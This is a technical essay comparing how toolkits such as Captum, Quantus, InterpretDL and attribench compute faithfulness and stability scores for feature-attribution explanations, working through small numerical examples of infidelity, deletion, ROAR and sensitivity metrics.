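Captum's developers use perturbations made of ones and zeros for contribution-type attributions to avoid double counting. Captum's code has a more general version of this rule, controlled by the flag `multipy_by_inputs` (spelled that way in the code).

The flag belongs to an optional wrapper for the user's perturbation function. The wrapper computes I, so the function only has to return the perturbed input. If the flag is off, I is the change in each feature. If it is on, which is the default, the wrapper divides that change by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value, or by the feature's value if there is no reference. With the flag on and a reference value supplied, I is 1 for a feature that moves all the way to its reference, 0 for a feature that doesn't change, and a fraction for a feature that moves part of the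 way.

In the small model, lowering a from 3 to 2 moves it a third of the way to zero, so its perturbation entry is ⅓. Lowering b from 1 to 0 gives an entry of 1. The contributions (6, 1) then correctly predict falls of 2 and 1 in the output, and score 0. The gradient (2, 1) predicts falls of ⅔ and 1, which is too low by 4/3 for a, and scores 0.89. With the plain perturbations, the gradient scored 0 and the contributions 8. Both attributions are right, but the setting of one flag determines which of them gets a perfect score.

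Captum's developers tell users to turn the flag off for sensitivity-type methods such as Saliency and leave it on for contribution-type ones. Le and colleagues tested both types, since Integrated Gradients and GradientShap normally return contributions, so no single setting is right for all three methods. If the flag or its equivalent stayed the same throughout the Captum run, Captum scored at least one method with the wrong calculation, and the order within that row is partly a result of the setting. The advice that comparisons within one toolkit are safe therefore holds only for attributions of the same type, or when the user adjusts the calculation for each type.

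Division can produce very large entries for features close to their reference value. The wrapper substitutes 1 for the distance only when the distance is exactly zero. A faint pixel with a value of 1/255, perturbed by 0.1, gets an entry of 25.5. This does no harm with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, because the pixel's contribution contains the same small factor, which cancels the division. Saliency has no such factor, so a few faint pixels at the edge of a digit could dominate its score if someone left the flag on by mistake.

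InterpretDL always sets I to 1 for every pixel that changed and 0 for the rest, so it treats every attribution, including Saliency's, as a list of contributions. attribench always multiplies the attribution by the plain perturbation, as in the published formula, so its users need to supply sensitivities or accept the double counting.

### Rescaling the attribution

The definition of infidelity contains no rescaling. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues mention that they "perform optimal scaling" before calculating it, so that the comparison between methods is fair, but they don't write out the formula. It appears in the documentation of the toolkits that copied it from the original code. If p is the predicted change IᵀΦ and d is the actual change, the program multiplies every prediction by

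β = E[p · d] / E[p²]

β is the multiplier that makes the predictions fit the actual changes as closely as possible. The program computes a separate β for each explanation of each image.

For the contributions (6, 1) with unit perturbations, the pair (p, d) is (6, 2) or (1, 1). So β is (6 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (36 + 1) = 13/37, or about 0.35, and the rescaled predictions are 2.11 and 0.35. Their squared errors average 0.22, compared with 8 before rescaling.

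Quantus users can choose to divide the attribution by its largest value, a cruder form of rescaling because the divisor does not depend on how the model responds. The next table gives the scores of both attributions in the small model under each calculation.

| Calculation | Gradient (2, 1) | Contributions (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain perturbations | 0 | 8 |
| Perturbations divided by the input | 0.89 | 0 |
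| Plain perturbations, rescaled by β | 0 | 0.22 |
| Perturbations divided by the input, rescaled by β | 0.62 | 0 |
| Plain perturbations, attribution divided by its largest value | 0.63 | 0.85 |

There is a good case for rescaling by β. Explanation methods return numbers in different units, and many people look at heatmaps only for their pattern, so it seems unfair to penalise a method for a constant factor. The penalty in the plain formula can be absurd. In the small model, the contributions score 8, while an attribution of (0, 0), which contains no information, gets a better score of 2.5.

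But rescaling also hides real errors. The attribution (4, 2) overstates every effect by a factor of two and still gets a perfect 0. So does (−2, −1), which has the wrong sign for both features, because β can be negative. Without rescaling, (−2, −1) scores 10. The rescaled metric is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether a feature counted for or against a loan application. Checking the sign of β would reveal the reversed signs, but none of the programs returns β with the score.

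InterpretDL's developers say in the documentation that they added the rescaling step to match the official code and that it isn't in the paper, but it is in the paper's appendix. InterpretDL and attribench always rescale. Captum offers the same calculation as an option that is off by default. Quantus's documentation lists no such option for infidelity. Developers could reasonably claim to have implemented infidelity correctly whether they followed the definition or the code.

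### Why some scores are in the thousands

In the four-way comparison, the two programs that rescale gave scores from 1.21 to 13.81, and the two that don't, at least by default, gave scores of 5,735 and above. These results fit rescaling as the cause of the gap better than they fit the survey's explanation, although both probably contributed.

The original code and InterpretDL use different perturbations, but their scores for each method differ by at most a factor of about two. So changing the perturbation can leave the size of the scores roughly the same when both programs rescale.

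The patches in Quantus are also too small to explain its scores. A 4-by-4 patch covers 16 of a digit's 784 pixels, or 2 per cent. If InterpretDL ran on an enlarged digit, its patches covered between 2 per cent and a third of the picture. Larger patches should change the output more, yet the Quantus score for Integrated Gradients was about 10,000 times InterpretDL's.

In the Quantus row, the square roots of the scores for Integrated Gradients and Saliency are about 157 and 2,314, which are the typical errors of their predictions. The actual output changes don't depend on the explanation, so if both were tested with similar perturbations, their predictions must have differed by more than 2,000. The large numbers therefore come from the attribution side of the formula, where β would have shrunk them.

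A mismatch of units could produce predictions like these. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 4-pixel patch can give an error of 2,314 only if the attribution averages about 145 per pixel, which is as implausible as the 900 in the Captum calculation. If they run from 0 to 255, an average of 0.57 would be enough. This is a guess, because Le and colleagues don't report the pixel scale. But β cancels any constant factor of this kind, while a program without β squares the factor and passes it into the score.

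Scores still depend heavily on the perturbations. Neither Quantus nor Captum rescales by default, and their scores differ by a factor of 4 for Integrated Gradients and 720 for Saliency. In the small model, the same formula gives the same contributions a score of 8 with unit perturbations and 0.000144 when both features receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Rescaling doesn't cancel this effect, because β adjusts the predictions, not how far the output moves.

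A small experiment could separate the two causes. Someone could save one set of perturbations, run Captum on it with rescaling on and off, and then repeat this with a second set. If rescaling is the main cause, the scores should fall from thousands to ordinary sizes within a single set. So far, the evidence that rescaling is the main cause is a pattern in a table of twelve numbers.

### How many perturbations a score needs

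Programs usually can't average over every possible perturbation, so they draw a sample, and the score changes from run to run. In the small model, each draw gives the contributions an error of 16 or 0 with equal probability, and the true score is 8. With ten draws, about one run in three gives a score of at most 4.8 or at least 11.2. With a thousand draws, the score is typically within 0.25 of the true score.

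For real models, the spread depends on the network and the perturbation. As a rule of thumb, if the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard error of the score is √(2/n) times the score, where n is the number of perturbations. That is about 45 per cent of the score for the default of 10 perturbations in Quantus and Captum, and about 4.5 per cent for the 1,000 in the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, who also averaged over 50 images. Occasional large errors increase the spread, and they are likely when only a few patches hit the part of the image that the model uses.

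In the four-way comparison, Quantus put Integrated Gradients ahead of GradientShap by 3.5 per cent. If each method had faced its own independent draws, reducing the uncertainty to half the size of that gap would take about 13,000 perturbations. Two scores, each from ten independent draws, would rarely be so close, so the runs may have shared their perturbations, or the errors may have varied less than the rule assumes. GradientShap also adds randomness by drawing its reference inputs at random. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell whether the order of those two methods in the Quantus row is real, although the huge gap to Saliency is not in doubt for that image.

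Rescaling also makes scores too good when there are few perturbations, because the program fits β to the same sample it then uses to measure the error. With one perturbation, β can always make the prediction match exactly, so every explanation whose prediction isn't zero gets a perfect score. In Captum, where rescaling is optional and the default is ten perturbations, the rescaled infidelity is still roughly a tenth too low on average.

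InterpretDL uses no random draws for images, so repeated runs give the same score. It slides patches of three sizes across the picture in steps of 8 pixels, giving 1,235 patches for a 224-pixel image. This favours the centre, because a corner pixel lies under 3 patches and a central one under 249. An explanation's errors near the edges therefore have little effect on the score. That is probably harmless for digits, which sit in the middle, but it matters for a medical scan with a lesion near the border.

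InterpretDL also stores the output changes for an image and reuses them for the next explanation of that image. attribench computes every method's prediction for each perturbation when it draws the perturbation. Both programs therefore test all the methods on the same perturbations, so an unusually disruptive patch worsens every method's score, and much of the noise in the differences between scores cancels. Captum users can get the same benefit by fixing the random seed before each call, if their perturbation function draws its noise from the generator they seeded.

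## Scores that remove features: deletion, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation

Infidelity depends on the size of the attributions, while an older group of metrics mostly checks their order. Pixel flipping, the example from the Quantus paper, is one of them. In general, the procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature, or a group of them, with a replacement value and record the model's output.
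3. Do the same with the next features, leaving the earlier ones removed, until some stopping point.
4. Summarise the recorded outputs in one number.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that pixel flipping and deletion are two names for this procedure. Insertion instead starts from a blank input and puts the features back, most important first, so a good explanation makes the output rise quickly.

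Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write the deletion score as

Del = (1/L) · Σ f(xₖ), for k = 1 to L

Here xₖ is the input without its k top-ranked features and L is the number of removals. A low score is good because it means the output fell early.

The model f = a + 2b outputs 1.9 at a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Of two explanations, one ranks a first and the other ranks b first.

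| Replacement value | Order of removal | Output after one removal | Output after two | Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | a, then b | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 (black) | b, then a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | a, then b | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | b, then a | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.45 |

With black as the replacement value, the explanation that ranks b first scores better. With 0.4 it scores worse, because b was already close to 0.4 and hardly changes. The contributions of a and b are (0.9, 1.0) measured from zero and (0.5, 0.2) measured from 0.4, so the ranking that scores better is the one based on contributions measured from the replacement value. The gradient, (1, 2), ranks b first in any case, so it scores better with black and worse with 0.4.

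### Turning the curve into a number

Programs can summarise the same outputs differently. The output starts at 1.9, falls to 1.0 when a is replaced with black, and falls to 0 when b is replaced too. Gevaert and colleagues' formula leaves out the starting output and gives 0.5. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) adds up all three outputs and divides by the number of features, which gives 1.45. The trapezoidal rule, the usual numerical estimate of the area under the curve, gives 0.975.

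All three formulas put the b-first explanation ahead by 0.05. The starting and final outputs are the same for both explanations, so the formulas' scores differ only by a constant. If a program stops before it has removed every feature, the last output depends on the explanation. The trapezoidal rule gives that output half the weight that a plain average does, so the two formulas could rank explanations with close scores differently.

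Programs can also remove the least important features first. A good explanation then keeps the output high, so a higher score is better. The two directions are easy to confuse. In their January 2024 preprint, Blücher and colleagues label the score for removing the most important features first "higher better", but their figure and a later formula make sense only if lower is better. The mistake probably comes from their equation, which uses a symbol for the input with only the listed features kept. A programmer who followed it literally would implement insertion, for which higher is better.

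Insertion is closely related to deletion that removes the least important feature first. If the explanation ranks a first, insertion onto a black input gives outputs of 0, 0.9 and 1.9. Deleting the least important feature first gives 1.9, 0.9 and 0, the same outputs in reverse order. Gevaert and colleagues state that the two scores are equal if the program processes every feature.

The two scores differ by a constant under their own formulas. The insertion average includes the complete input and leaves out the blank one, while the deletion average does the opposite, so the scores here are 1.4 and 0.45. The gap is the difference between the model's outputs on the complete and blank inputs, divided by the number of features. It is the same for every explanation of an input, so it doesn't change how they rank. It is negligible for an image with 50,000 pixels, but with a ten-column table it may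 be large enough that a reader expecting equal scores suspects a bug.

Gevaert and colleagues process at most 15 per cent of the pixels. With this limit, deletion and insertion measure different things, because deletion tests the model on nearly complete images and insertion tests it on nearly blank ones.

### Ranking the features

A program needs rules for handling signs, colour channels and neighbouring pixels before it can rank features.

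An earlier example showed that taking absolute values can reverse a pixel-flipping result. Blücher and colleagues measured the effect on real images, using a score where a random control gets 0 and higher is better. Gradient times input scored 0.05 with signs and 0.19 with absolute values, while Integrated Gradients barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.24. Gradient times input probably scored lower with signs because the program averaged the attributions within each image patch, which let positive and negative values cancel out.

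Colour images raise the same problem within a single pixel. Suppose one pixel has attributions of 3, −3 and 0 for its red, green and blue channels, and another has 1, 1 and 0. Averaging the channels ranks the second pixel higher, while taking the largest absolute value ranks the first higher. Gevaert and colleagues mention both rules as possible definitions and use the average.

They also score groups of neighbouring pixels, or segments, but their text and formula disagree on how. The text defines a segment's attribution as the average of its pixels' attributions, while the formula averages their absolute values. A segment with one pixel at 3 and one at −3 gets 0 under the text and 3 under the formula, so one careful implementation could rank it last and another could rank it first.

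Implementations also need a rule for ordering features with tied scores. Integrated Gradients with a black reference, for example, gives every black background pixel of a handwritten digit a score of zero. A sorting routine will put these pixels in some order, often by position. That order doesn't matter if removed pixels are replaced with black, but if they are replaced with grey, the metric's result depends partly on it.

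Whether a score removes pixels or patches affects which explanation methods it favours. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient methods, which produce sparse maps of scattered pixels, beat other methods most of the time. They suggest comparing only methods with similar maps. On the larger images, Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with coarse maps did well on some metrics and methods with fine maps did well on others. They think the two groups may need different tests, but say this needs more research.

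### The stopping point and the output

The number of features removed can matter as much as the order. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, applied pixel flipping to two image networks. With Integrated Gradients, the output at first fell much faster than with the other methods, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. In a program that stops early, the steep drop would raise the method's score, while a program that continues to the end would also count the flat part.

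Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15 per cent because an image looks less like the training data as more pixels are removed, which makes the model's output harder to interpret. This is a good reason to stop early, but stopping there leaves most of the ranking untested.

The program also has to record either the raw class score or the probability, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes features that raise the raw score of a class but raise the scores of competing classes more. Suppose a model with two classes gives a picture raw scores of 1 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", so the probability of "dog" is 0.27. If removing a feature lowers both scores to 0, the raw score for "dog" falls by 1, but its probability rises to 0.5. Ranking that feature highly for "dog" is therefore right in a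 program that records raw scores and wrong in one that records probabilities.

Gevaert and colleagues also propose a score that uses the outputs for all the classes. It counts how many features the program has to remove, in order of importance, before the model predicts a different class. This count is the same for raw scores and probabilities, since both have the same top class, but it doesn't measure how far the output fell.

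The table below compares four published set-ups. Stassin and colleagues used the pixel-flipping code in Quantus. The BEExAI settings come from its paper and from *Metrics*, the documentation page for its scores.

| Set-up | What the program removes | Replacement value | What it records | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | Pixels, up to 15% of the image | Dataset average; also noise and blur | Raw class score | Average, without the starting output |
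| Stassin and colleagues, with Quantus | Pixels, in 224 steps | Black; also white and two kinds of noise | Probability | Quantus returns the whole curve; the researchers took the area |
| Blücher and colleagues | Between 25 and 5,000 patches | Five kinds, from the dataset average to generated images | Probability | Sum with both end points, divided by the number of patches |
| BEExAI | Table columns, by percentage | Zero | A performance measure | Area, divided by the number of columns |

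No two rows match, and a paper could reasonably describe any of them as deletion. The Quantus row shows that a toolkit may leave the final step to the user. Stassin and colleagues got a list of outputs for each image and had to choose the area themselves.

### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion uses only the order of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation also uses their sizes. The program picks a random subset S of the features, adds up their attributions, replaces all of them at once and records how far the output falls. After many subsets it computes the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the sums and the falls:

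FC = corr( Σ Φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

A score of 1 is best. The formula does not specify the size of the subsets, how many to draw, the replacement value or the output. By default, BEExAI draws 20 subsets, each containing 20 per cent of the columns. Its developers chose 20 per cent because it separated the explanation methods well enough, and 20 draws as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

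Gevaert and colleagues use the same calculation but call it Sensitivity-n, where n is the subset size, and they draw 100 subsets. Ancona and colleagues had defined Sensitivity-n as a property that an explanation either has or lacks, namely that the attributions in every subset of size n add up to the change in output. Since no method has this property for every n, the metric measures how closely an explanation approaches it.

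A correlation ignores constant factors, as rescaled infidelity does, but it does penalise reversed signs. Attributions with every sign reversed score −1.

Faithfulness correlation cannot detect a constant added to every attribution when all the subsets have the same size. For f = a + 2b + 3c, with every input at 1 and a replacement value of zero, the correct contributions (1, 2, 3) score 1. The attributions (101, 102, 103) also score 1, because adding 100 to each one raises every subset's sum by the same amount. Yet they would make the three features look almost equally important. A program that mixed subsets of different sizes would not give them a perfect score.

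The score is noisy when it is computed from few draws. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the data are roughly normal, the standard error is about 0.17 with 20 draws and 0.08 with 100. In a table with five columns, 20 per cent of the features is one column, so there are only five different subsets and most of the 20 draws are repeats.

In images, 100 subsets are a tiny sample of all possible pixel subsets, so Gevaert and colleagues tried removing whole segments instead of pixels. They computed both versions 100 times on each of 256 images. The segment version had a higher signal-to-noise ratio on every dataset, and the improvement was largest for the biggest images.

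### What the replacement value actually is

Replacing pixels with zero may not make them black, because image programs usually normalise the pixels first, by subtracting the dataset average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero is then the average colour. In the red channel of ImageNet photographs, with the usual constants, black is about −2.1.

"Random" is just as ambiguous. Stassin and colleagues tested two kinds of noise: "random", which draws values between 0 and 1, and "uniform", which draws values between the smallest and largest in the image or patch. If the program applies them to normalised images, "random" covers only brightness levels from about 49 to 71 per cent in the red channel, which is a fairly even grey, while "uniform" can give any value from the image's darkest to its brightest.

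A "mean" baseline can use the average of the dataset or of each segment. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of an image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid much less from the model than using any single colour for all the segments. It hid even less when the image was split into more segments, because small segments are nearly uniform and their average is close to the original. An explanation method could look unfaithful under this setting simply because the program removed very little information.

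Noise has the opposite problem, since it can disrupt the model wherever it lands. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this by including random masking in a pixel-flipping comparison. It concludes that the output falls partly because the removed pixels carried information and partly because isolated missing pixels produce an image unlike any in the training data. A fast drop in the output therefore does not by itself show that the explanation found the important pixels.

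### How much the scores change

Stassin and colleagues ran 14 metrics from Quantus on nine explanation methods and three dummy maps that don't explain anything: a random control, the output of an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. The main test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, with a further 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10.

They averaged each method's scores over the images, ranked the methods under each replacement value, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For pixel flipping, τ was below 0.2 for some pairs of replacement values. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.2 means that the two rankings order about 26 pairs of methods differently.

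Selectivity, which removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, was much steadier. Its τ never fell below 0.85, so there were at most about five switches. The replacement value may matter less when a metric removes whole regions, although the two metrics could differ in other ways.

A more basic problem is that none of the faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummy maps poorly for every network and dataset. With one of the networks, pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random control well. One monotonicity metric ranked the centre blob best or worst, depending on the dataset. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several replacement values in any experiment of this kind.

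Gevaert and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They ran 14 explanation methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each, and compared three replacement values: the dataset average, noise and blur. On ImageNet, the correlations between versions of the same metric ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. They consider these generally quite high, conclude that the versions are largely redundant, and suggest choosing one sensible replacement value at the start.

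Gevaert and colleagues took one explanation method at a time, correlated its scores across images, and averaged the result over the methods. Their figures show whether two versions agree about which images a method handles well. An image that the model classifies very confidently may get a high deletion score under any replacement value, which would produce a high correlation even if the versions disagreed about the best method. Stassin and colleagues instead compared the order of the methods directly. Stassin and colleagues' warning therefore carries more weight for someone choosing an explanation method.

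### Separating the ranking from the filling

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports that evaluation strategies based on perturbing pixels give conflicting rankings. Blücher and colleagues set out to count the conflicts and find their cause. They built 40 versions of pixel flipping from three choices:

- 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches per image;
- five ways of filling a removed patch: the dataset average, part of a random training image, one colour from the same image, an estimate from the surrounding pixels, or a picture generated by a diffusion model;
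- two networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and different training.

Forty versions of the pixel-flipping test ranked six explanation methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs. They produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Integrated Gradients ranked ahead of two common rivals when patches from random training images replaced the removed ones, and behind both when generated patches did. Reversing the order of removal reversed both results.

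To measure how disruptive each version was, they removed patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original class. The type of filling affected this average most, with a typical spread of 0.19, followed by the number of patches (0.07), the network (0.06) and the patch shape (0.04). The number of patches was as closely related as the filling to whether a version gave the usual ranking, and more closely related when the program removed the least important patches first. A benchmark that reports its replacement value but not its patch size therefore omits one of the two most influential settings.

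The effect of a filling also depended on patch size and on the model's training. Simple fillings such as the dataset average disturbed the model less with large patches, while more elaborate ones, which continue the surrounding picture, worked better with small patches. One of the two ResNet-50 networks still recognised images with large parts covered in a constant colour, probably because it had learned to ignore such areas during training. The same default can therefore disturb one network much more than another with the same architecture.

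Blücher and colleagues attribute the conflict to how far a good explanation can outperform random removal in each version. Suppose the probability averages 0.2 when the program removes patches at random. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, removing the most important patches first can lower this average by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. Disruptive fillings therefore make the most-important-first test nearly useless, and gentle fillings do the same to the least-important-first test.

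Their solution is to subtract one score from the other:

SRG = (score with least important first) − (score with most important first)

In the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the random average cancels out and the maximum is always 1. Across the 40 versions, SRG produced 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring low-ranked methods. For one explanation method, the variance of the SRG score across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate improvements over random removal.

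This is a large improvement, but SRG still depends on the replacement value. In the model f = a + 2b at (0.9, 0.5), the explanation that ranks b first scores 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 when the replacement value is black and 1.30 − 1.45 = −0.15 when it is 0.4. The explanation that ranks a first gets the same scores with opposite signs, so which explanation scores higher still changes with the replacement value. SRG corrects for how strongly a replacement value disrupts the model, but it cannot correct for one that changes which feature matters more.

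The same dependence appears when an explanation method has its own replacement value. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with different fillings and scored them with pixel flipping. When the test filled removed patches with estimates from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filling scored 0.47, and those computed with the dataset average scored 0.40. Even 0.40 was higher than the best score among methods that need less computation, 0.35.

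### Retraining the model after removal

All these scores are weak because they run the model on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), proposed in 2019, tries to avoid this. It computes explanations for the whole dataset, removes the top-ranked features from every image, and retrains the model on the altered images. If the explanations found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate. In this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than random removal.

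Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because they think it measures how well an explanation describes the data rather than the model. The retrained model can use parts of the image that the original model ignored. They add that the mask itself can be informative, since it may have the shape of the object it covers.

Cai and colleagues trace the poor scores to a related assumption. ROAR scores an explanation as if it should identify every feature useful for the task, but an explanation can only identify the features its model uses. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the model uses only the first. A perfect explanation ranks the first column highest and gives the second no importance. After ROAR removes the first column, the new model learns from the second and is just as accurate, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score.

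Signed attributions make the problem worse, because ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions and leaves those with large negative attributions in the image. These remaining features are often highly relevant, since a feature can be evidence for another class and still appear in images of this one. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such features become more informative after the removal.

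For example, suppose a certain pattern appears in 40 of 100 class A images and 60 of 100 class B images. The pattern is evidence for B, so it has a positive attribution in B images and a negative one in A images. Highest-first removal deletes it from all 60 B images and leaves it in the 40 A images. Although removal is meant to destroy information, it raises the accuracy that a classifier can reach using only this pattern from 60 to 70 per cent, because every image that still has the pattern belongs to A.

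Cai and colleagues confirmed the distortion on three image datasets by removing 90 per cent of the features and averaging over five runs. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than removing features at random. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another.

They propose two changes. The program can rank features by the absolute value of their attributions, which solves the sign problem but not the problem of duplicate information. Alternatively, it can keep only the top-ranked features and measure the new model's accuracy. An explanation then only has to identify useful features, not all of them. In this version, the correct explanation of the two-column table gets a perfect score.

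Full retraining is also slow, so they suggest fine-tuning only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, for a tenth of the epochs. This is about 100 times faster. The fine-tuned model also stays closer to the original, because the layers that extract features from the image don't change.

The final comparison uses the accuracy after keeping the features with the highest signed attributions minus the accuracy after removing those with the largest absolute attributions. A higher score is better. SRG similarly combines two directions of removal.

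| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat results that match this order as evidence that their test works. This evidence is weak because, like BEExAI's argument for absolute values, it relies on results looking as expected. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because the test replaced features with the same value that the method uses as its reference input.

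The argument about signs doesn't depend on that expectation, and it is the strongest part of the paper. The result for Swin-T, a transformer network, is interesting because the expected winner nearly fails. Cai and colleagues suggest cancellation as one explanation. For f = (a − b)² at a = b = 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both features 0, because the gradient is zero all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Yet replacing either feature with zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

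## Stability scores and model-randomisation tests

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, whereas infidelity and deletion change the input and measure the effect on the model's output. If two loan applicants differ by one dollar of income and the model treats them alike, most people would expect nearly the same explanation for both. To test for this stability, a program generates explanations for an input and a slightly noisy copy, then measures the distance between the two explanations.

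### The formulas

Below, e(x) is the explanation of the input x, x′ is a noisy copy, and ‖ ‖ is the size (norm) of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity in their infidelity paper. It is the furthest the explanation moves when the input moves by at most r:

SENS = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity takes the mean over the noisy copies instead of the maximum. The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, divides by the distance that the input moved:

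L = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves the same way on nearby inputs. They trained a small network on two classes of points and found that some noisy copies of a point kept its predicted class but had internal activations like those of the other class. The explanation should change for these copies, because the model reaches its prediction differently.

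They therefore propose scores that compare the change in the explanation with a change in the input, in the network's activations or in its output. *OpenXAI* gives the input and output versions as

RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖e(x)‖) · max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

ROS = (‖f(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) · max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

Relative input stability (RIS) is the percentage change in the explanation for each 1% change in the input. Relative output stability (ROS) uses the predicted probabilities in place of the input, and relative representation stability (RRS) uses the activations. Despite the names, a high score on any of them means an unstable explanation.

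Suppose method A's explanation has size 10 and moves by 0.2, while method B's has size 1 and moves by 0.1. The input has size 5 and moves by 0.05, and the output has size 0.8 and moves by 0.004.

| Score | Method A | Method B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, as defined | 0.2 | 0.1 | B |
| Sensitivity, divided by the explanation's size | 0.02 | 0.1 | A |
| Lipschitz estimate | 4 | 2 | B |
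| RIS | 2 | 10 | A |
| ROS | 4 | 20 | A |

B moves less in absolute terms, and A moves less relative to its size. Dividing the change by the explanation's size, like rescaling in infidelity, makes methods with different units comparable, but it exaggerates small changes when the explanation is close to zero. If an explanation of size 0.001 moves by 0.002, the relative change is 200 per cent, although the explanations before and after the move both correctly give every feature almost no importance.

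With a single noisy copy, RIS and ROS always rank the methods identically, because neither the input change nor the output change depends on the method. They can disagree only when the maximum falls on different copies or when a program averages over many inputs. Using the output change instead of the input change therefore does less to account for the model's behaviour than the formulas suggest, at least when comparing methods.

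### Captum, Quantus and OpenXAI

The table compares the default settings of Captum and Quantus with the settings in OpenXAI's published experiments.

| Choice | Captum | Quantus | OpenXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Maximum sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity, average sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, as separate metrics | RIS, RRS and ROS |
| Norm | Frobenius | Frobenius | Euclidean |
| Division | By the size of the original explanation | By a norm whose subject the documentation doesn't specify | By the size of the explanation and by the relative change in the input, activations or output |
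| Noise | Uniform, up to 0.02 per feature | Bound of 0.2 | Normal, standard deviation 0.00001 |
| Noisy copies | 10 | 200 | 1,000 drawn, 100 kept |
| Summary | Maximum | Maximum or mean, depending on the metric | Maximum |
| If the prediction changes | Keeps the copy | Keeps the copy; an option returns no score instead | Discards the copy |

The norm is the only choice all three share, because the Frobenius and Euclidean norms are equal for a vector.

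Le and colleagues' survey reported that average sensitivity in Quantus is the same metric as sensitivity in Captum, but Captum's code and documentation contradict this. Captum's function is called `sensitivity_max` and returns the largest of its ten values. The Captum developers' 2020 paper also describes a maximum, so they did not switch after the survey. The nearest counterpart in Quantus is Max-Sensitivity, which the toolkit's PyPI page lists separately from Avg-Sensitivity.

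Taking the maximum instead of the average can change which method looks more stable. Suppose one method's explanation moves by 0.1 for nine noisy copies and by 1.0 for the tenth, while another's moves by 0.3 every time. The first method looks more stable by the average (0.19 against 0.30) but less stable by the maximum (1.0 against 0.3).

A maximum also depends on the number of copies. If one copy in fifty makes the explanation jump, a run with 10 copies has an 18 per cent chance of including a jump, compared with 98 per cent for a run with 200. More copies make an average more precise but push a maximum upwards. A Quantus maximum would therefore tend to exceed a Captum one even if the noise and the division were identical.

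The noise differs by a factor of ten between Captum and Quantus, and its size relative to the input range depends on how the input is scaled. Captum's 0.02 is 2 per cent of the range for pixels from 0 to 1, about half a per cent for ImageNet photographs after the usual normalisation, and negligible for pixels from 0 to 255.

The denominator Quantus uses matters as much. The documentation names a function for the denominator but not the quantity it measures, so users have to read the code to find out. If that quantity is the explanation, doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged, as in Captum, but if it is the input, the score doubles.

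On the same page, the function's signature also sets uniform noise and no normalisation of the attributions, while the parameter descriptions give Gaussian noise and normalisation as the defaults. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* uses neither set of defaults. It computes maximum sensitivity with 10 samples and a bound of 0.1, which is a twentieth of the default samples and half the default noise. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* list a fix to the maximum-sensitivity code in version 0.4.2, so the version matters too.

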